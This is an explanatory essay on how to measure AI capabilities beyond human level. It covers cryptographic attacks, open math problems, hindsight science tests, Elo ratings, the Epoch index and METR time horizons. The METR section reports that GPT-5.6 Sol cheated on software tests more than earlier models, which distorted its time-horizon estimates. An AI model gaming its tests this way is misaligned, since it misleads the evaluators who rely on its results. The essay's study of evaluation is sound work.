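An evaluator can make a factoring problem harder by using longer primes, without having to imagine how a stronger system would solve it. But how hard it is to factor a number of a given size depends on what methods exist. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100 can skip dividing by the 23 primes up to 83, because 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97. This trick works quickly on numbers of any length if the two primes are close enough together. An evaluator who didn't know it might choose two neighbouring 300-digit primes and set an easy problem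 that looked impossible.

Cryptographers have long experience with tasks of adjustable size, because they choose the size of a key so that cracking it would take too much computation. HAWK is a method of signing digital documents designed to resist quantum computers. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK. The Hacker News (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates of the work needed to break three sizes of HAWK.

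| Version | Estimated work before | Estimated work after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The figures for the two larger versions count elementary computing operations called gates, so they are not directly comparable with the figure for the smallest. HAWK did not change between the two columns. A better idea reduced the work needed for HAWK-256 by a factor of about 67 million, and an evaluator could measure that improvement without having thought of the idea.

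People can test the attack directly only on the smallest version, by generating fresh keys and trying to recover them. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, so the figures for them are calculations. Anthropic's researchers also attacked a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Changing the number of rounds is another way to adjust difficulty, and it lets cryptographers measure progress against a cipher long before anyone can break the full version.

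Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, published on November 30, 2026, are a more important case. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography protects secrets with hard problems, such as finding the shortest step between any two points. Some schemes use lattices with extra algebraic structure to be more efficient. Two of these schemes, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are American standards for protecting data against future quantum computers.

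Anthropic's main result was a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains that the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial. If n is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed, the running time grows roughly like n^(log n), which is much slower than exponential growth. When n doubles from 256 to 512, n^(log n) grows from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while 2ⁿ grows from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

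Those figures leave out other factors, which are enormous. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards, and that earlier attacks would take far fewer operations than the new one. Adding components while n stays at 256 also makes the standards more secure, and the new attack slows down very quickly as components are added. So an evaluator could increase at least two sizes in a structured lattice, n and the number of components. An evaluator who increased n would have expected the problem to become much harder for quantum computers, but it would have become only somewhat harder.

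Even the general rules for how difficulty grows can turn out to be wrong. CIRG mentions in passing that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how quickly certain logic puzzles become harder as they get longer. Evaluators can make a task bigger without imagining the solution, but their estimate of how much harder this makes it depends on current methods and assumptions.

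Anthropic shared its results on the lattice attack with several experts from the panel on November 16. Two weeks later, they could identify the structure the attack exploits and explain why it does not threaten the standards at present. They used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate the computing resources it would need. Nobody has a quantum computer nearly large enough to run the attack, so they had to judge it from the mathematics.

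Within weeks, the experts could say what the new idea behind the attack did, but not what it would lead to. Before the paper was out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that people could no longer consider these structured problems hard for quantum computers. After it appeared, he added that the practical effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve how the attack scales with the number of components (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). The panel expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will reach the standards.

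### Unsolved problems as test items

Evaluators who run out of hard questions with known answers can use questions that nobody has answered. In the largest trial so far, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 research problems in mathematics, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 of the problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

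Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions cover about 6% of all the problems the model tried. Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of the results, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The repository warns that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Xena says that all three withdrawn papers lacked Lean proofs, but so did more than half of all the papers, so this could easily be chance.

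A proof checker has a great advantage over an answer key written by experts because it can accept a correct proof even when the experts are wrong. The unitary synthesis problem, which Aaronson helped pose in 2007, is whether a quantum computer can carry out any quantum operation efficiently, given the right source of yes-or-no answers. Aaronson (2026) says in *The Mathocalypse* that the model proved the opposite of what most people in the field expected. An evaluator who relied on the prevailing opinion would have marked the proof wrong.

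The collections choose their problems in very different ways. Many of the early AI successes came from the thousands of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, so the selection largely reflected one man's taste. Leech and colleagues note that the October results include 90 from a list of the top 500 open problems, but AI systems compiled that list. Researchers have completed a second round of First Proof, which The Washington Post describes as an effort by mathematicians to establish what AI can do.

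The organizers of a public leaderboard for formal proofs in Lean ask contributors for hard problems that are usually not open, preferably ones with a published informal solution. This gives up the chance to see something new, but when a system fails, the evaluator knows that a solution exists. Failure on an open problem is harder to interpret, because the statement may be false, impossible to prove or disprove, or just slightly too hard for the system.

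Experts can misjudge how hard an open problem is even when they can state it exactly. In October, before the full Riemann hypothesis was settled, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined that anyone could prove this intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis.

Success rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI had reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, compared with 9% in October even with the partial solutions. The model had different problems to solve, and it almost certainly hadn't become five times worse. Without a common measure of the problems' difficulty, the two rates can't be compared.

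Evaluators learn even less from failures. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports what OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said when the company released its ten August results: it had tried other major problems without success and had not yet solved any Millennium Prize problems. The following month, OpenAI announced a solution to one, on the behaviour of fluids. A failure doesn't set an upper bound on what a system can do in the way that a success sets a lower bound, especially if nobody knows how much effort went into the attempt. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish which cryptographic systems resisted their attacks and how much effort they put into each, which would at least make failures comparable.

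Most open problems also allow only a pass or a fail. OpenAI released no result for more than 3,600 of its 4,000 problems, and an evaluator can't tell the near misses among them from the hopeless attempts. Some problems allow partial credit because their answers come with a number. The Riemann hypothesis is that certain points all lie on a line at ½. OpenAI's October result showed that none lie beyond ⅞, and the November proof showed that they all lie at ½. OpenAI's model also reduced the time needed to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers from about n^2.37 to n^2.25. An evaluator can rank systems by how much they improve such a number.

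An open problem also stops being a reliable test once its proof is public, because later systems may have been trained on it, so the October release made 372 problems unusable for future tests. Evaluators can always create another factoring problem by multiplying two new primes, but mathematicians take years to accumulate good open questions.

### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

One of the October results shows how far people can check a result before they understand it. The Unique Games Conjecture, by the computer scientist Subhash Khot, concerns a kind of colouring puzzle. Each point in a network is given one of k colours. Each link has a rule that, for any colour at one end, allows exactly one colour at the other. The aim is to satisfy as many rules as possible.

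Khot conjectured that these puzzles are hard even for someone who would accept a very poor solution. If he is right, then for any small fraction ε, there is a number of colours k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some colouring satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules from puzzles where no colouring satisfies more than ε of them. (NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.) Aaronson explains that, if the conjecture is true, it is also NP-hard to do even slightly better than one of the main existing approximation methods on many practical optimization problems.

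OpenAI's model proved the conjecture, and the proof came with a Lean certificate. Aaronson wrote the next day that humans apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. He quoted messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture. She said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She got a clear statement of one part of the argument only by asking OpenAI's Astra model to combine claims from across the paper.

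She also said that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing a possible solution as a very long string, so that a checker can catch mistakes by reading only a few places in it. Specialists already had a "long code" and a "short code", and Moshkovitz could tell that this was neither.

The kernel could verify the proof using only the statement and the steps. Recognizing that the proof contained a new idea took someone who knew the old ideas well enough to notice that it used none of them. Moshkovitz noticed this before she understood the construction. A Lean certificate would look much the same for a proof that used the long code, so an evaluator who counted certificates would have recorded a success and missed the new idea.

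Her difficulty with the paper is weak evidence that the idea is beyond human minds, because bad writing would cause the same difficulty. She expected people to learn a great deal from the proofs and still suspected that a more natural one exists. An earlier case suggests that people can catch up quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture from 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the model used ideas from a distant field, and that human mathematicians substantially improved its result within weeks. People could clearly conceive of those ideas, although no one had thought of them in this context.

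The Unique Games proof also doesn't show how far ahead of people the system was. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists heard rumours that the proof was coming and rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. The proof would pass the same check whether human experts would have needed two more years or fifty to prove the conjecture.

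### Asking for discoveries that people have already made

Mathematics and cryptography are unusual in having such reliable checks. No program can verify a legal strategy or a new theory of disease. In the sciences, though, evaluators can sometimes check a system's answers against discoveries they already know about. They train the system only on texts from before a chosen year, then ask it for something people discovered later, which it has to conceive of itself.

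The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This task is much easier than the one Genewein and colleagues imagined for a model limited to texts from before Newton, because by 1911 the published literature included special relativity, the unexplained 43 arcseconds in Mercury's motion and Einstein's early work on gravity and light.

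Those ingredients would make the answer easier to mark. A correct theory has to produce Mercury's 43 arcseconds without being adjusted to fit. It also has to bend starlight passing the sun by about twice the amount Einstein calculated in 1911, so a system that got only as far as he had by then would earn partial credit. Evaluators could adjust the difficulty by moving the cutoff. A cutoff in 1850 would exclude the Mercury anomaly, and one in early 1915 would leave little to discover. They could set a similar task in biology by asking a system limited to texts from before 1875 for the common-cause theory of heredity that Darwin missed.

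Later knowledge can easily leak into such a test. An old book may have a modern introduction, or a scanned page may carry the wrong date. The evaluators also know the answer and may reveal it in their questions. Asking "could gravity be the curvature of space and time?" gives away most of it. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models learn from, so the system might just be too weak.

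Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a milder version with ordinary models and recent science in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into 17,429 questions, which asked six models whether each advance would happen, when, and by what method. They scored each model on events after its training data ended. The six were GPT-5.4 and older or smaller models, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

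In one advance on opioid painkillers, researchers found that they could strengthen pain relief in mice, without worsening the effects on breathing, by using drugs that make a receptor favour releasing a molecule called GTP over binding it. When GPT-5.4 was asked to pick the most promising of four approaches, it chose a different one. It also predicted that the advance would come in November 2029, almost four years too late.

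Across the whole set, GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. It did much worse when it had to propose a method itself. A language model graded these proposals for resemblance to what the scientists had done, and they averaged 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. A hindsight test is meant to show whether a system can conceive of an idea, and only the open questions test this, because the multiple-choice questions supply the idea.

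But the low score for resemblance may be too harsh. The proposals from the six models averaged between 4.8 and 6.0 for feasibility, so the grader rated many of them as workable. A different method that works is still a good discovery, and marking it down for differing from what scientists did first repeats the mistake in SWE-bench Verified's faulty tests. The Mercury check is better in this respect because it would accept any theory that gives the right motion.

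All six models scored close to 50% on the yes-or-no questions, about what they would get by guessing. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that models are poor at judging which advances will happen. However, GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on events from before its training cutoff, many of which it could have read about. If the answers were available to the model and barely helped, the questions can't be measuring foresight alone. For the same reason, the small difference between its scores on earlier and later events does not show that a test is free of leakage.

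All the models also tended to predict that advances would come later than they did, by an average of nine and a half months for GPT-5.4. Human forecasters of AI progress have often made the same mistake. For a sample of 500 events, Wu and colleagues then let the models search for information published before the cutoff. This improved the forecasts but left a substantial gap.

Even a hindsight test with no leaks and perfect marking could only check for things people now know. Suppose one system, starting from the texts of 1911, worked out all of today's physics, and another worked out all of that and the physics of the next century. Both would get full marks, and the evaluators might well mistake the second system's further results for errors.

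## Scales without a fixed maximum

Chess ratings, unlike hindsight tests, have no maximum. A player's rating depends on results against other players and can keep rising as long as the player has opponents left to beat.

### Ratings from contests

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the system that most chess organizations now use. Each player has a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts the score, counting a win as one point and a draw as half:

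expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The gap is the player's own rating minus the opponent's. A 200-point advantage gives an expected score of 0.76, and a 400-point advantage gives 0.91. After each game, the player who scored more than expected gains points and the other loses points. A player who beats someone 200 points stronger scores 1 against an expected score of 0.24. With a typical multiplier of 20, the winner gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points.

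This is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of a question. The practical difference is that somebody has to write harder questions for a test, while in chess every stronger engine is a harder opponent for all the others.

Opponents can still be too hard to be informative, as the results of a player in 100-game matches show.

| Opponent's advantage | Expected points in 100 games | Chance of losing every game, if none are drawn |
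|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24 | practically none |
| 400 | 9.1 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 800 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1,200 | 0.1 | 90% |

The opponents in the last two rows are as far apart as a strong club player and a grandmaster, but someone who loses nearly every game to both can hardly tell which is better. Manheim makes the same point about grandmasters, who could not necessarily tell from playing an engine whether it was slightly or far better than they were.

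A chain of intermediate players solves the problem. Suppose five players stand between the weakest and the strongest, each 200 points above the last, and each plays 100 games against the next. The standard error is about 41 points for each of the six links and about 100 points for the whole 1,200-point gap. If the weakest and strongest players spent the same 600 games playing each other, there would be a 55% chance that the weaker one scored nothing, in which case the gap would have no finite estimate. According to Manheim, people learned by ranking programs against one another that chess engines did not become wildly better than the best humans until about a decade after Deep Blue.

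Such a scale requires players of intermediate strength. A program that won every game against every opponent would have no finite rating, just as a perfect test score gives no finite estimate of ability. Its developers could probably create the intermediate players by running a series of weaker versions with less computing time.

A chain also assumes that one number can describe each player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in more than 97% of their games. The program did not play Go well by normal standards, but it had learned to lure KataGo into a particular kind of blunder. Elo ratings cannot represent a program that beats KataGo but would lose to many of the people KataGo beats.

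### How draws hide differences

The highest official chess rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. CCRL, a group of volunteers who run matches between chess engines, rates the strongest at roughly 3,600. If the two scales were equivalent, Carlsen at his best would be expected to score between one and two points in 100 games against that engine. But very few games link the human list to the engine list, so the comparison is loose.

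The best chess engines now draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position. If one engine wins 10 games out of 100 and draws the other 90, it scores 55%, which corresponds to a gap of only 35 Elo points. With one win and 99 draws, the gap is 3.5 points.

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. That would limit how high a rating could go, even though the rating formula has no maximum. Suppose an engine makes a losing mistake in one game out of twenty and otherwise holds the draw. A perfect player would score 52.5% against it and be rated only about 17 points higher. Noughts and crosses is an extreme example, since a careful child can draw with any opponent, however intelligent.

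Organizers of engine tournaments get around this by starting games from lopsided positions and having each engine play both sides. The stronger engine may then win with the better side and draw with the worse one. This works well, but someone must again choose the test items. If the position is too even, both games end in draws, and if it is too lopsided, each engine wins once. The organizers have to find positions near the boundary between a win and a draw for players much better than themselves, which they can do by trial, using the engines' results.

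### Predicting the win without predicting the moves

Ratings work without any insight into the moves because we can know that a player is strong without knowing what the player will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, explained in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that he could not predict Garry Kasparov's moves against an ordinary opponent, since anyone who could always do that would be as good as Kasparov. He could still confidently predict that Kasparov would win.

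Yudkowsky then imagined a second player who picks moves at random, using the probabilities Yudkowsky would give to Kasparov's moves. If he thinks there is a 15% chance that Kasparov will push a certain pawn, the random player pushes it 15% of the time. Yudkowsky is equally uncertain about each player's next move, but he expects Kasparov to win and the random player to lose. His belief that Kasparov is strong is therefore a belief about how the games will end, and he can test it against the results even if every move surprises him.

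The argument applies directly to systems that evaluators do not understand, but only under some conditions that chess happens to satisfy. One is that everyone agrees on what counts as winning. The rules of chess define checkmate, so a spectator who understands nothing else about the game can see who won. If a superhuman system advised a government on schools, someone might predict that its advice would succeed. But ministers who disagree about what schools are for would also disagree, ten years later, about whether it had, so the prediction would be no easier to check than the advice.

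The player also has to be trying to win. If Kasparov were teaching a child, he might lose on purpose, and a spectator who didn't know that would underestimate his strength. Yudkowsky's confidence also came from Kasparov's record, without which Yudkowsky would have had no particular reason to expect a win.

### Counting what happens in the world

Some tasks have no opponent but have outcomes that nearly everyone agrees on, such as whether a car injured someone. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that the driverless taxi company Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This comparison didn't require experts to judge whether the cars steered or braked correctly.

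Where human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes, Waymo's cars had 18, a reduction of 82%. Cars twice as safe as Waymo's would have nine, a reduction of 91%, and cars ten times as safe would have 1.8, a reduction of about 98%. However much safer cars become, the reduction can rise by at most 18 percentage points from Waymo's 82%.

Ratios such as "ten times as safe" have no fixed maximum, but evaluators estimate them by counting crashes, and a count cannot go below zero. Suppose a self-driving car has no injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 1,000. If its true average over that distance were three crashes, it would still have about a 5% chance of having none. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the car is at least 330 times as safe as human drivers, but cannot tell whether it is 1,000 or a million times as safe. Each tenfold improvement takes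 about ten times as many miles to demonstrate.

The crash count for driverless cars probably can't reach zero, because other drivers can hit even a parked car. Manheim thinks evaluators probably cannot distinguish driverless cars that avoid accidents caused by humans from those that don't. This seems too pessimistic about the total, because Waymo's figure covers the crashes its cars were involved in, and a car that avoided other people's mistakes would have fewer of them. But he is right that evaluators can't tell from the total which skill lowered it.

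Operating rules, like speed limits, can also hide ability. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a stretch closed for construction, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. While the pause lasts, Waymo's record contains no new evidence about how well the cars drive on freeways. Fortune also reported Waymo's statement that the incidents involved no injuries or collisions. If so, a count of injury crashes, the agreed measure, would leave out the incidents that led California to act.

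### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Most AI benchmarks have neither opponents nor real-world outcomes, but evaluators can link them in much the same way as chess players. The Epoch Capabilities Index, made by Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. It uses systems that took several benchmarks to work out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. Each system has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases:

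expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 1. System A scores 80% on the old one and 10% on the new one, so the new one is 3.6 units harder. System B took only the new benchmark and scored 82%, which puts it 3.7 units above A. The formula predicts that B would have scored 99.4% on the old benchmark, where the benchmark could not have measured it accurately. With enough such overlaps, an evaluator can compare two systems that never took the same test.

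The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says that a value means nothing on its own. As with Elo ratings, there is no maximum. In theory a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI gives these estimates, based on data from September 1, 2026:

| System | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
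| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The best scores have risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the models before them. Extending the faster trend gives a best score of about 169 in early December 2026, with a 90% range from 165 to 175.

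The interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, equal to about five and a half months of progress at the recent rate. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all score within 1.5 points of Claude Fable 5, so the index can barely rank the four. The intervals have been widening as systems improve, partly because of how the scale works. GPT-5's score is fixed, so it has no interval, and intervals are narrower for scores close to a fixed point than for scores far from it.

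Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* calls the index "saturation-proof". The index still works when any one benchmark saturates, because the old results still help to place older systems and harder benchmarks can take over. But if a system scored close to 100% on every benchmark, the formula would show only that its capability was high, not how high.

Epoch publishes separate indexes for areas such as mathematics and software, and it scores a system in an area only if the system's results fall between 5% and 95% on at least two of that area's benchmarks. A system that scored above 95% on all the mathematics benchmarks would therefore get no mathematics score, even if it were the best at mathematics. The rule is sensible, since any score would be mostly noise. Epoch also needs benchmark scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out contests with Elo ratings, which are the tests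 least likely to reach a ceiling.

One number can also hide large differences in what systems are good at. Amin compared 34 models' scores on a programming benchmark and a science benchmark and found a correlation of 0.72, so one score accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13 percentage points lower in science than predicted from its programming score. Epoch warns that a highly specialized system may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field. An index that averages over many tests is a poor way to find an unusual ability, and a completely new ability would not affect the index unless it raised scores on existing benchmarks.

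### Measuring in human working time

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, bases its scale on how long tasks take human experts. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. The AI system is usually several times faster than the expert.

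To estimate this, METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, that a program can score automatically. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success, p:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(human time)

The 50% horizon is the human time at which the right-hand side is zero. If b were 0.6, for example, a system with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Such a system may still always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so human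 time was only a rough guide to what was hard for it.

METR's formula for time horizons assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead let the data determine the shape of the curve relating human time to difficulty. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Hours and minutes are easier to understand than Epoch's points, but equal increases in the time horizon do not represent equal increases in ability.

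The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and used an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's scale is therefore better for measuring how fast systems are improving than for measuring how capable any one of them is.

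### When the longest tasks run out

METR can estimate a system's time horizon only if the system solves some tasks and fails others, as Understanding AI explains. By early 2026 the best systems were failing very few. Ajeya Cotra pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software-engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Of all 31 tasks longer than eight hours, only five had measured human times, according to METR (2026). David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," about the estimate for Opus 4.6, which had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

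METR's *February 2026 progress report* described its task set as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR could say that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but not how much longer it was. The scale had no maximum, but in practice it had begun to give only lower bounds.

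Near that limit, small decisions about scoring make an enormous difference. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had found in any other public model it had tested in the same way. R&D World gives the results under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
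| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

The confidence interval for the middle estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is between five and six years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. If the set had contained many longer tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol clearly failed, how METR treated a few runs would have mattered much less.

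METR added longer tasks later in the year, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. Paying several experts to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, and it will be much more expensive when the tasks take a year. If the factor of 2.3 from the earlier analysis also applied to these estimates, a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92.

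A horizon also depends on which tasks people choose. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at an 80% success rate, using data that OpenAI and Google published on how their systems do on work inside the companies. Estimates that convert Epoch's index into METR's units were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the horizon at Google. Naam takes this as evidence that influential charts exaggerate what AI can do. It is at least good evidence against treating a horizon as a general property of a system. METR says much the same about its own tasks, which are cleaner than most real work and need less background knowledge.

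Human working time cannot measure a task that nobody can do, because METR averages the times of people who succeeded. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians worked on it for 167 years before an AI system helped prove it. Nobody knows whether a human proof was five years away or 500. Evaluators cannot solve this by adding up the times of short tasks, because METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Human working time is still a good measure of systems that do what people do, including those that do it for longer.

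### A definition that leaves humans out

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without referring to humans at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they describe an agent that acts in an environment, observes what happens and receives rewards. The environment could be a maze, a chess opponent or a stock market. An agent's intelligence is its expected reward across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

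Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Σ means adding up the results for all environments.

The sum includes every task that a computer could present, from noughts and crosses to tasks no human has conceived, so evaluators don't have to choose the tasks. They also don't need to know the best action, because the environment supplies the rewards. This is as close as anyone has come to a test whose content does not depend on what its makers can imagine.

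But no one can calculate the result. Even K is impossible to compute in general. Suppose a program could find K for any string of symbols. Then a slightly longer program could search through all possible strings in order and print the first whose K is over a million bits. That program would need only a few thousand bits plus the length of the K-finder. If the K-finder were itself a million bits long, the search could look for a K of over a billion bits instead. Either way, the program would print a string that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so no program can find K for every string.

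Legg and Joel Veness later approximated the measure by testing simple learning agents in environments generated from random short programs. This gives actual scores, but most of the environments are tiny puzzles, and the evaluator is again testing on a sample that someone's method selected.

The definition also depends on the programming language used to measure K. An environment that takes ten bits to describe in one language might take a thousand in another, and so carry almost no weight. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a suitable choice of language can put even a poor agent near the top of the scale. Legg and Hutter removed the human examiner's choice of questions, but choosing a language has the same effect, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

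This scale does have a maximum, because the rewards never exceed 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI reaches it, but no computer could run AIXI. Two real systems, both far more capable than humans, might get almost the same score because they perform differently only in complicated environments, each of which has a tiny weight. But someone might care a great deal about one of those environments, such as the one that contains medical research.

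### What a higher number means

Of these scales, Elo has the clearest meaning. A gap of 400 points means that the higher-rated player is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, whoever the players are. Epoch can give its index some meaning by converting a system's index value into expected percentage scores on benchmarks that people can inspect. For a system far above all the benchmarks, though, every expected score would be nearly 100%. Evaluators would know that the system was better than those below it but would have no example of anything only it could do.

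Even if Epoch measured a system at 200 with no error, a regulator would still have to test separately whether it could design a virus or manipulate an election. People can make a reasonable guess from what systems with slightly lower scores do, but the guess gets worse as the gap in scores widens. For an ability that no earlier system had, there is nothing to extrapolate from.

In 1972 Bobby Fischer had a chess rating of 2,785. If someone had told him that a machine would one day reach 3,600 on the same scale, he could have predicted that he would score about 0.9 points in 100 games against it. But he could not have predicted from the rating how it would beat him, or that it would be unable to play draughts.

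## Grading answers when nobody knows the right one

People can rate a chess engine without knowing the best move because the rules determine who won. Evaluators have no such rule for deciding whether a shadow on a scan is cancer, so they usually rely on what experts say. Manheim's example of an AI system that detects cancers no doctor can see shows the problem with relying on experts.

Suppose 1,000 patients are scanned and 100 of them have cancer. Radiologists spot 80 of the tumours, miss 20 and raise no false alarms, and evaluators use their verdicts as the answer key. Four AI systems that also raise no false alarms would score as follows.

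| System | Tumours found | Score against the radiologists' verdicts | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses some visible tumours | 60 | 98% | 96% |
| Agrees with the radiologists on every scan | 80 | 100% | 98% |
| Finds half of the tumours they miss | 90 | 99% | 99% |
| Finds every tumour | 100 | 98% | 100% |

A perfect system gets the same mark as a careless one when both are graded against radiologists' readings. Each extra tumour a system finds raises its score until it reaches the radiologists' level, and lowers its score after that.

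Later diagnoses could correct the answer key, but Manheim doubts that anyone will check. Some tumours also grow so slowly that doctors never notice them, so detecting one would stay on the record as a false alarm.

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from seeing what the alternative would have led to. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a judge who keeps a suspect in jail, so nobody learns whether that person would have committed another crime. Similarly, when doctors overrule an AI system's choice of drug, nobody learns how the patient would have responded to it. Researchers could give some patients the recommended drug in a trial, but they would struggle to get approval if guidelines advise against that drug.

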